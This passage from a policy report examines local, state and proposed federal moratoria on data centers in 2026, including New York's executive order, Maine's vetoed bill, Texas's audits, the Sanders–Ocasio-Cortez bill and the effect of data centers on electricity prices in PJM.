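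A city's refusal, like a county's, can have limited effect. San Marcos, Texas, voted 4–3 in June 2026 to exclude data centers from every zoning district. No data centers were proposed inside the city, but at least two were proposed just outside it in unincorporated Hays County. The county lacks zoning authority, which is also what undid Hill County's moratorium. In Michigan, the City of Saline paused data centers while a utility won approval to supply a 1,383 MW project in Saline Township, a separate local government. The city's moratorium does not affect that project, which could run about 520,000 B300 chips.

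Local governments copy moratoria from one another, so a developer that moves next door to avoid one may find the neighbors drafting their own. Adhikari found 88 jurisdictions whose meeting records cite another place's moratorium as a model or a reason to act. El Monte, California, considered using nearby Montebello's ordinance as a template, and residents of Carroll County, Georgia, pointed to the city of Palmetto. Michigan went from two township moratoria in November 2025 to about 34, including some still pending, by April 2026.

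Developers still have many places to try. Of the more than 9,000 cities and counties that GatherGov monitors, 295, or about 3 percent, have adopted or extended a moratorium. Most of the rest lack the land or power for a large campus, so the share of suitable sites under a moratorium must be higher, but nobody has measured it. Robert Montejo, a lawyer who represents data center developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoria lead investors to shift projects to places with more predictable rules. His clients benefit if officials believe this, though Scheetz made essentially the same argument when he voted no.

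Some developers seem to abandon a site after the local government refuses their project. In Howell Township, Michigan, the developer of a $1 billion campus backed by Meta withdrew its rezoning request after a six-month moratorium. The trackers follow governments rather than projects, so they cannot show whether such a campus was later built elsewhere.

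## New York, Maine and Texas: limits imposed by a state

A developer rejected by one county can try another, but it will usually need air and water permits from the same state agencies in either place. States also regulate the utilities that connect new sites. In 2026, officials in three states tried to use these powers to restrict data centers. New York's governor paused environmental permits, Maine's legislature passed a broader moratorium that its governor vetoed, and Texas's governor delayed grid connections and later also stopped permits.

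### New York's Executive Order No. 62

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would impose a one-year halt on state permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more. Governor Kathy Hochul did not immediately act on it, but on July 14 she issued Executive Order No. 62, which made New York the first state with a data center moratorium.

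The order applies to the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), the state's environmental agency. According to *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, the DEC must hold every application for a "discretionary" approval to build or expand a large data center, unless it had declared the application complete before July 14. An approval is discretionary if officials have to judge whether to grant it. Discretionary approvals can include wetland, air, water and stormwater permits, according to *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

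The pause covers data centers that use or can use at least 50 MW, enough for about 18,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Because the threshold includes what a site can use, a developer can't avoid the pause by promising to run a bigger site at low power. Buildings on the same or adjoining land count as one data center, so splitting a campus into separate applications shouldn't avoid it either. Developers can avoid it by building smaller, and Davis Polk suggests that clients consider redesigning their projects to stay below 50 MW.

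Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. So is Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that gives New York universities computing power for AI research. A commercial developer might argue that a site for training models is also mainly a research facility, and the state would then have to decide whether the exemption covers it.

The order has a larger gap for projects that need no discretionary state approval. It does not pause "ministerial" approvals, which officials must grant to any applicant who meets fixed requirements. Davis Polk's examples are registrations and coverage under the state's existing general permits for discharging water. The order does not pause local permits either, so a developer that needs only local and ministerial approvals could build a data center of any size during the pause.

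A site that takes its electricity from the grid has a better chance of using this route than one with its own gas turbines, because a large power plant normally needs a full air permit. This fits poorly with Hochul's statement that data centers would have to generate their own energy or pay a premium to use the grid (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). For now, the pause can delay the permits for that generation, while the order only tells the state's utility regulators to consider new charges for using the grid.

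### The missing deadline

Hochul's office announced a pause of up to one year, but Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order contains no such limit. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service (DPS), which oversees utilities, submits its findings and a final "generic environmental impact statement", which reviews a whole type of development instead of a single project. The DPS must hold a public hearing and take comments, then assess data centers' energy demand, water use, air pollution, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. If that takes two years, so will the pause, unless a governor changes the order.

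Most of the other work that Hochul ordered does have a deadline.

| Task | Responsible agency | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for towns negotiating with developers | Empire State Development | Mid-September 2026 |
| Working group's report on grid connections | DPS | Mid-October 2026 |
| Technical conference on connecting large users | DPS | December 31, 2026 |
| White paper with a full proposal on connections | DPS | February 12, 2027 |
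| Review of the rules for withdrawing water | DEC | July 2027 |
| Generic environmental impact statement | DPS | No deadline |

The guidance for towns covers what they might ask of a developer, such as money for schools and childcare, local hiring and union labor agreements. The DPS must also consider a "Grid Acceleration Fund", which data centers would pay into before connecting. Part of the money would insure other customers against the cost of grid equipment built for a data center that never uses it. Ohio's utility commission dealt with the same risk by making data centers pay for most of the power they reserve.

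These tasks suggest that New York is preparing to allow large data centers on stricter terms, much as Ireland did after its four-year restriction. All the studies concern the effects of the buildings and their electricity use, not the AI models that companies might develop in them, so a finding that AI itself was dangerous would not keep the pause in place.

### Objections and an unsigned bill

Business groups and construction unions said the order would send jobs to other states. Stacey Sikes, the acting head of the Long Island Association, warned that "investment and innovation will locate elsewhere". Mark McManus, president of the national plumbers' and pipefitters' union, called the pause a job-killer. Ed Ra, the Republican leader in the Assembly, accepted the need for care but said that the state's environmental reviews had already made it less competitive. They made these forecasts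 within a day of the order. If the forecasts are right, New York will lose the investment and the country's total computing power will hardly change.

Environmental groups mostly wanted Hochul to go further. Laura Shindell of Food & Water Watch noted that the order leaves out smaller data centers that residents have opposed. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, welcomed the order but argued that it would work best with the legislature's bill.

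Besides pausing permits, the bill would set rules meant to outlast the pause. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the bill would apply renewable energy and labor requirements to sites of 5 MW or more. Residents near a proposed data center would receive notice of its expected energy use, water use and tax breaks before a public hearing. The bill would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers.

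The order is stricter than the bill in one respect. The bill would exempt any project whose construction had started by the time it took effect, but the order has no such exemption. A developer that has already started building could be unable to continue if it still needs a state permit and the DEC had not declared its application complete by July 14.

Hochul's office said she chose an order because negotiating the bill with legislative leaders would take time. The order's 50 MW threshold covers most of the proposals pending with the state's grid operator, according to Hughes and Chayes. DLA Piper reports that the operator had nearly 12 GW of data center requests in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had arrived in 2025. The order doesn't halt grid connections, so developers can keep their places in the operator's queue while they wait for permits.

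Hochul had not signed the bill by September 2, although legislators were touring possible data center sites to build support for it, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). She often leaves controversial bills until late in the year, and in mid-December 2025 she signed one on medically assisted dying.

The order could also face a court challenge, though when DWT wrote in July it was uncertain whether anyone would sue. DWT lists several open questions, including whether a governor can suspend permit processing at all and whether the order creates new regulations without the usual rulemaking procedure. Developers that have already invested heavily may claim vested rights, as one has in Chatham County, North Carolina. Others could object that the state is treating similar projects differently because of the status of their paperwork. If Hochul signed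 the bill, the governor's authority would no longer be in question, because the halt on permits would rest on a statute.

### Maine and the mill in Jay

Maine came close to adopting a statewide moratorium three months before New York. Its bill, L.D. 307, would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). The moratorium would have been harder to avoid than New York's order because its threshold was lower and developers could not have gone ahead with local permits alone. Its end date was also fixed, so the length of the pause would not have depended on how quickly an agency finished a study.

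Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, 2026, because it did not exempt a data center planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The project had strong local support and was already under contract, and Jay has struggled to replace the jobs it lost when the mill closed. Mills would have signed the bill with that exemption. She called a moratorium "appropriate" given the effects of massive data centers in other states (Office of the Maine Governor, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*).

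Legislators had tried to write an exemption process for projects in Jay and Sanford, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Melanie Sachs, the Democratic representative who sponsored the bill, called the veto "simply wrong". Nearly all Democratic legislators had voted for L.D. 307, but Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that its support was well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. That left Maine's towns to set any limits, and several adopted their own in November.

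Mills's point about Jay was reasonable, because people often defend local moratoria by saying that a community should decide what gets built there, and L.D. 307 would have overruled a community that wanted a data center. But if Maine had exempted one town with high unemployment, it would have been hard to refuse the next. New York's order treats projects according to the status of their applications, which avoids naming favored projects but can be just as arbitrary for a town waiting for jobs.

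### The Texas audit

Texas is a more important test than New York or Maine because so many companies want to build there. According to figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026), it has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States. Texas also offers some of the most generous tax incentives. In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott appeared with Google's chief executive and called Texas "the epicenter of AI development".

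Abbott, a Republican, began to change course as the November 2026 election approached. On June 10 he told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, to make data centers pay for the electrical infrastructure they need. On August 3 he directed them to audit every data center seeking a connection before letting any more move forward. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) attributes the decision to more than 474 GW of connection requests, over five times the Texas grid's record demand. About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers.

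Most of those data centers will never be built. Ninety percent of 474 GW is about 427 GW, which would cost nearly $13 trillion at Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, or apply before they have a customer. An audit that removes such requests could greatly shrink the queue without preventing any construction. Ohio's new tariff probably had this effect.

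For each project, the state wants to know:

- what tax breaks and other public money it expects
- how much electricity it will use, and how much it will generate itself
- where its water will come from and how it will cool its computers
- what it will do about noise, light and traffic
- who owns and controls it

Any project that does not meet the requirements is to be denied a connection. The answers on ownership and electricity would also help anyone trying to track frontier compute by showing who plans to control each large site, but Abbott did not ask what the computers would be used for.

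The immediate delay was modest. ERCOT paused Batch Zero, a study it had been preparing to assess connection requests of 75 MW or more as a group, and postponed the notices it owed applicants on August 7. But Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) found no imminent effect on the April 9, 2027 date for the study's results. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that data centers already in operation were unaffected.

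The August directive also left developers the option of generating their own power off the grid. On September 21, Abbott ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits to data centers. This largely closed off that option, because a new gas plant needs an air permit. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* that the halt lasts until ERCOT and the state's water planning agency finish their audits. Abbott wrote that TCEQ would issue "no permits sought by data center projects" and set no minimum project size. Because the state controlled both the grid and the air permits, it could stop developers from avoiding the grid restrictions by building their own gas plants.

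No Texas county could have imposed the pause that Abbott did. Hill County's moratorium lasted two weeks because Texas counties generally lack zoning authority, whereas state agencies already control the approvals that Abbott paused. The federal order of June 2026 on connecting large users also doesn't cover ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. It does cover New York's operator, so any attempt by New York to slow grid connections could conflict with a federal effort to speed them up.

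Abbott's pause was even easier to end than New York's. Once the agencies have the information they asked for, permits and connections can resume, even if the audits show that data centers will use a great deal of water and power. He gave no completion date when he announced the audit. In a *STATEMENT* (2026), the campaign of his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, complained that the pause "could be for one day".

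### What a governor can do alone

Hinojosa had called for a moratorium in July, before Abbott ordered his audit, and she defeated him in November. She promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" that would stop all new permits until the legislature passed laws to protect Texans. According to Bickerton, those laws would:

- require data center companies to hire skilled, licensed union labor
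- ban non-disclosure agreements
- make companies prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water
- end subsidies for data centers
- make a company's water contract unenforceable if it threatens a community's supply
- give residents a say in whether and how data centers come to their area

A University of Texas poll of 1,200 registered voters in August found that 57 percent opposed a data center in their own community and 30 percent supported one. That suggests the promise of a statewide halt was popular, although the question was about local data centers.

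Hinojosa can do some of this without the legislature, such as keeping Abbott's pauses in place or asking the agencies to extend them. Her campaign had argued that Abbott could impose a moratorium by emergency executive order, and as governor she could try that herself. But Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said in August that "the governor's powers are limited" unless the legislature meets, according to HPPR's *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026). The chair of the utility commission, which Abbott relied on for his audit, had also asked legislators for more authority over the industry. A developer that sued over a long emergency moratorium could cite both.

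She can't deliver most of the permanent protections by herself, because ending the tax breaks, changing contract law and setting labor requirements all need legislation. Texas legislators meet in regular session only every other year, with sessions starting in January 2027 and January 2029. If they reject her conditions in 2027, she will have to call a special session, give up the moratorium or try to keep it going until 2029. Ending the moratorium on her terms depends on legislators who may oppose those terms, so it could last much longer than Abbott's. It could also give her a strong bargaining position, because companies waiting for permits would have a reason to press legislators for a deal.

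Ohio and Georgia also elected new governors in November. Ohio's governor appoints the utility commissioners and the head of the state's environmental agency, and so could attempt a pause similar to those in New York and Texas. In Georgia, voters elect the utility commissioners, so the governor has less influence over electricity than over environmental permits. In both states, the legislature would have to pass any permanent ban or change to the tax laws.

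### Leaving the state

A developer facing a state limit has to move to another state rather than the next county. It then needs a different utility, new permits and a new tax agreement, and it may lose the money it has spent on land and engineering. This should deter or at least delay some projects. State limits matter less for AI training, because a very large training site doesn't need to be near its users and could go in almost any state with enough power.

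By July 2026, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had looked at several Texas sites for a data center that could match or exceed its two existing ones near Memphis, Tennessee, which have an estimated combined capacity of 1 GW. A Texas moratorium might stop that project or move it to Tennessee or a third state. The company could still run its existing computers near Memphis and upgrade their chips.

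## The proposed US federal moratorium, which adds AI safety to the reasons

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill in Congress, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers throughout the United States, so a company that cannot build in Texas or New York could no longer try another state. Its sponsors also present it as a way to slow down AI, a reason local officials almost never give when they pause a data center.

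### From a campaign to a bill

In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups, including Food & Water Watch and Greenpeace USA, wrote to Congress asking for a national moratorium on new data centers. Their main reasons were electricity bills, water use and pollution, similar to those of the counties. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, called for a moratorium the same month.

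In a statement on February 23, 2026, after Denver's mayor announced a moratorium, Sen. Bernie Sanders agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity, and gave additional reasons. He warned that AI would eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and said some experts feared it could become smarter than humans and escape human control.

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on March 25. He announced it with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". In support, it cites more than 100 communities that had enacted their own moratoria, although those mostly concern power, water and noise, and the bill's purpose is much broader.

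### What the bill would stop

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an AI data center in two ways. One covers any site whose operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. This definition sets no minimum size and treats training and inference alike.

A site also qualifies, whatever its computers do, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment typical of AI. The equipment can be either liquid cooling that reaches individual components or a single rack (a cabinet of servers) with at least 20 kilowatts of power. About ten of Nvidia's B300 chips would reach 20 kilowatts, and a standard rack of 72 uses about 140 kilowatts. The hardware test is easier to enforce because officials don't have to find out what the computers are doing, but it would also cover large sites that do scientific computing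 or ordinary cloud work on dense hardware. Unlike New York's order, the federal bill has no exemptions.

Construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed" once the bill becomes law, so developers would have to stop work on half-built sites. The moratoria in Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore all let projects with existing rights continue, and those projects probably account for much of the growth that followed.

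The ban on upgrades could matter just as much, because without it operators could get more computing from the same electricity by replacing their chips. The bill does not define "upgrading", but it counts server racks as part of the data center, so installing newer racks would probably be illegal. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office, describes a ban on "expansion" instead. If a court read the bill that narrowly, operators could keep replacing their chips.

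Companies could still run their existing data centers and use them to train new models, which limits how much the bill could slow AI.

The secretary of energy could enforce the moratorium through subpoenas, inspections and conditions on future permits, but the bill sets no fines. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy, water, emissions, noise, wages and finances. Although the bill is meant to slow AI, the reports wouldn't have to include the number of chips or the models that a company trains on them.

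Companies with half-built sites would probably sue for compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The government could rely on *Tahoe-Sierra* less than a typical county can, because this pause has no end date and would stop projects that developers had already invested heavily in.

### What Congress would have to pass

The moratorium would last until Congress had enacted one or more laws to ensure that:

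- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, partly through policies to prevent job losses
- new or upgraded AI data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject these data centers
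- the data centers receive no government subsidies and create union jobs

At least one of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. *Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary of the bill, says the required legislation "is not limited to" these items.

Congress could ban subsidies fairly easily, but it is much harder to see how a law could ensure that no new data center worsens climate change, or prevent AI from displacing workers. The bill doesn't assign an agency or court to decide whether Congress has met these conditions, so in practice Congress would decide for itself. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

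Either way, ending the moratorium would take a new law. AI companies can now keep building without any action by Congress, but under the bill they would need it to act, which would give them a reason to accept safety and labor rules that they might otherwise oppose. Congress would have the same bargaining position nationally that Gina Hinojosa could have in Texas.

The bill is less helpful to a community that wants a data center. Residents would gain the power to approve one only after the moratorium ended. Until then, a town like Jay, Maine, whose plans led the governor to veto a state moratorium, could not proceed.

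### The chip export ban

The bill is also meant to stop companies from building abroad instead. From the day it became law, the secretary of commerce would have to prohibit exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI at scale. It would also cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a country.

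Probably no country would qualify at first, because each would need its own versions of laws that Congress had yet to pass, including approval of AI products before release and measures to share AI's gains with workers. Ireland, the Netherlands and Malaysia would therefore lose access to US hardware for new AI sites.

If the ban worked, it would prevent the kind of displacement that may have helped Johor after Singapore's pause. A company could still find land and electricity in Malaysia, but it could not legally equip the site with Nvidia chips. Enforcement would be difficult because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, and many never need to enter the United States. It would depend largely on how far American officials could apply US export law to goods made abroad.

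### Extinction warnings, jobs and power bills

The bill's opening findings, where Congress states its reasons for a law, are mostly about AI itself. Six of the ten items in the first group concern AI or robots replacing workers. Another quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Only one describes the effects of a data center, Meta's site in Louisiana, which is expected to use three times as much electricity as New Orleans, according to the bill.

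A second group of findings lists calls to regulate or pause AI. They include a 2023 open letter whose signatories asked companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely.

The findings do not mention household power bills, which appear only among the conditions for ending the moratorium. This suggests that the sponsors' main concern is AI and that the effects of data centers are secondary. Ocasio-Cortez's announcement has a somewhat different emphasis. Its summary of the safety condition replaces "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability", although she also refers to the "existential harm" that AI poses to society.

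The difference in purpose affects when a moratorium can end. A county can lift its pause once it has studied the local effects and written a zoning code. The federal moratorium would continue even if every data center had its own clean power supply and made no noise, because Congress would still have to regulate AI products and protect workers.

Congress is also better placed than a county to impose a moratorium for AI safety reasons. A county's moratorium normally needs a planning purpose, and the danger of a future AI model has little to do with land use in any one place. Congress can regulate AI directly, so it wouldn't have to present a safety measure as a zoning decision.

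### Support in Congress

The Senate bill had no cosponsors as of April 21, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. A week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a moratorium was not under consideration as a House committee prepared to vote on data center energy legislation.

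Some cosponsors emphasize local complaints more than the dangers of AI. *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from the office of an Alabama Democrat, cites demand for water and other public resources in her district. André Carson of Indiana spoke about household costs and jobs in *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026). They may support the moratorium without wanting to slow AI for safety reasons.

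The November elections improved the idea's prospects by giving Democrats control of both chambers. On November 17, Food & Water Watch held a press conference outside the Capitol at which current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill. According to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), the speakers included:

- Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, a cosponsor and the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms for most House votes
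- Chellie Pingree of Maine, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department
- Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, who had just won their seats

Pingree's reasons were energy prices, the grid, pollution and health. McGovern came closer to the bill's argument when he said that President Trump and the White House were "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI".

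Frank Pallone of New Jersey may matter more than any of the speakers. He is the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the House bill, and he called for a national moratorium in June. CREFC, a commercial real estate finance group, said in *House Committee Advances Data Center Energy Bill* that he would probably become chairman if Democrats won the House. But he was not one of the bill's nine original cosponsors, so he may want a moratorium with different conditions. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill because unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

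On November 11, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress passes a "bill of rights" guaranteeing that electricity rates will not rise (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*). Hawley has also investigated OpenAI and questioned experts about who is liable when AI "goes rogue", but his moratorium could end without any new AI safety law.

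Other senators support narrower moratoria. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, backs local ones, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wants one for his state. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), distinguished a coalition "demanding accountability" from one prepared to stop construction nationally. He considers a national moratorium a "blunt and economically costly response" to a real problem with electricity costs.

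Possible presidential candidates are also divided. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, presents Ocasio-Cortez's bill as competing with a resolution from Ro Khanna, a California representative, that proposes a data center bill of rights. Such a resolution normally states principles without the force of law. Both politicians could use the issue to appeal to rural and urban voters.

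### The White House and the China argument

The Trump administration wants more data centers, and much of its case rests on competition with China. It called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that year that the country faced two existential threats: a nuclear-armed Iran and losing the "AI arms race" to China. The moratorium's sponsors use "existential" to describe the harm AI itself could do.

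Trump has also dismissed local opposition. According to Cohen, he said a community would turn down AI data centers only if it wanted to be "backwards and poor".

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, also rejected the idea of a moratorium, according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal* (2026). The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and slow critical services, the Washington Examiner reported in March.

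The bill's findings partly support the China argument. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as open to a slowdown only if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as open to one only if other countries also slowed down. The bill would stop American data center construction whether or not either condition was met, and it has no provision to lift the moratorium if China keeps building.

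Sanders's office says the export ban would stop a global race. The ban could hurt Chinese companies that rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, but the United States already restricts direct exports of advanced chips to China, and Chinese firms such as Huawei make their own. The ban would therefore restrict Malaysia or Ireland more than China, and the sponsors do not have a complete answer to the objection.

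### The bill on who pays for power

The House instead passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill about the cost of data centers' electricity. A committee approved it 52 to 0 in July. The full House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16, according to *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026). Its lead sponsors were Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat.

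Evans said that large data centers "must cover the full costs" of the upgrades they require, but the bill only requires state regulators to consider a federal standard. Under that standard, data centers of 100 MW or more would pay for the new power plants and lines they need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. The committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) sets regulators a first deadline one year after enactment. It amends a 1978 law that requires states to consider federal standards but not to adopt them.

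Ohio and other states have already adopted tariffs with a similar aim. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" that trend (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

Evans also said the bill "codifies" Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to build, bring or buy their own power for new AI data centers. But a state could consider and reject the federal standard, which would leave the pledge voluntary.

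Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked a Republican attempt to pass the House bill and proposed an alternative. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026) reports that he objected because the House bill did not go far enough. Senate Republicans planned another vote before the midterms, according to ABC News' *Republicans tee up bill on data centers* (2026), but the bill had not passed by mid-November. Trump had said he would sign it.

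The main proposals from members of Congress differ in whether they stop construction and what they require.

| Proposal | Stops construction? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill | Yes, nationally | Laws on AI safety, workers, power bills, the environment and local consent |
| Hawley's moratorium | Yes, nationally | A law guaranteeing no electricity rate increases |
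| Warnock's moratorium | Yes, in Georgia | Projects must avoid higher bills, pollution and secret deals |
| GRID Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | No | Data centers must have their own power source |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | No | States must consider making large data centers pay for grid and power upgrades |

The cost legislation could make data centers easier to build. A company that can spend $30 billion on a gigawatt of AI computing can probably afford its share of a power line, and residents who no longer expect higher electricity bills may have less reason to object. People who oppose data centers because of those bills could reasonably count that as a success, but it could also remove one of the most widely shared reasons to refuse a project, which would hurt efforts to slow AI.

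### Whether Washington can overrule a county

Preemption could make local moratoria irrelevant. Congress probably has the power to override local limits on data centers, and it has overridden local limits on other infrastructure. A 1996 law prevents local governments from using zoning to shut out mobile phone service altogether, and a 2005 law gave FERC exclusive authority to approve terminals for liquefied natural gas.

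The Trump administration has been more cautious about preempting state rules on data center siting than other state AI rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to draft a proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws. He told them to leave out state laws on data center infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms. That exception could be broad, depending on how officials wrote the reforms.

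Neither the moratorium bill nor the Ratepayer Protection Act would stop a county from rejecting a data center. The moratorium bill would eventually strengthen local control, because Congress would have to give affected communities the right to reject data centers. That right would conflict with state laws that limit local control, such as West Virginia's.

FERC's June 2026 order on connecting large electricity users is the closest the federal government has come to overriding local limits. It could make it harder for states to restrict data centers through grid connections, but a developer with a guaranteed connection would still need county zoning approval.

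## How well the electricity, water and grid complaints hold up

The Ratepayer Protection Act treats data centers as a threat to other people's electricity bills. That has been fair in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest since mid-2025, but national data, which end in 2024, slightly support the opposite view. The complaints about reliability and water are also well founded in some places and weak in others. Even where a complaint is sound, a local pause often can't fix the problem.

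### How one customer changes everyone's bill

Much of an electricity bill pays for power lines and plants that cost the same however much power people use. Suppose a utility has $600 million a year in such costs and sells 10 TWh, which works out to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 2 TWh and the utility needs no new equipment, the figure falls to 5 cents. If the utility must spend an extra $240 million a year to serve the data center, and spreads the cost evenly across all customers' usage, it rises to 7 cents. It stays at 6 cents if the extra spending is $120 million a year.

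A large new customer can also raise wholesale electricity prices because, in many regions, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price that every plant receives. The increase then applies to all the electricity sold, including power from plants that would have run anyway.

*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a review partly funded by Google's charitable arm, cites evidence on both sides of whether data centers raise other customers' bills. One analysis it cites found that customers in seven states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers. A data center may pay for its own substation while the utility classifies the larger lines behind it as a general reliability upgrade and charges all customers for them. Another study, covering California, Oregon, Virginia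 and Mississippi, found that a typical 100 MW data center paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. That surplus helps other customers, but it depends on regulators making data centers pay for their own grid upgrades.

### The capacity auctions in PJM

The strongest evidence of harm comes from PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, whose territory includes Virginia's data center cluster. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. The price per megawatt rose more than ninefold, from $28.92 a day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 a day for the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

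| Delivery year (from June) | Price per MW per day | Data center load in PJM's peak forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | 21,470 MW |

The price levelled off largely because of a temporary price cap, even as the forecast kept climbing. Without the cap, the 2027/2028 price would have been nearly $530.

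Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates the data centers' share by recalculating auction results with only the data center load changed. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes to data centers $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion in charges, and $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the charges in all four auctions. An earlier report quoted by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, called the tight market "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers".

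The cost to a household is noticeable but not enormous. A household that draws 2 kilowatts when the whole system peaks would account for about $21 a year in capacity costs at the 2024/2025 price and $240 at the 2026/2027 price. If data centers caused 46 percent of the $240, they cost that household about $9 a month.

In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for sites that had not been built, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Customers will pay for the extra capacity even if some of those sites never open.

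Without the expected boom, some owners might have retired old plants or dropped plans for new ones, and prices would then have fallen by less than the monitor's calculation implies. Slow construction of power plants is also as much a cause of the shortage as fast construction of data centers. On the other hand, the $29.4 billion leaves out effects on the price of electricity itself and on transmission charges.

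That omission matters because capacity is a small part of the total wholesale cost of power. PJM's wholesale cost rose from $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026, and the price of electricity itself accounted for 61 percent of the increase. Data centers' effect on capacity charges was $11.11 per megawatt-hour, just under a tenth of the 2026 cost. Politicians who blame data centers for the whole increase are claiming much more than the monitor measured.

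### What happened to retail rates

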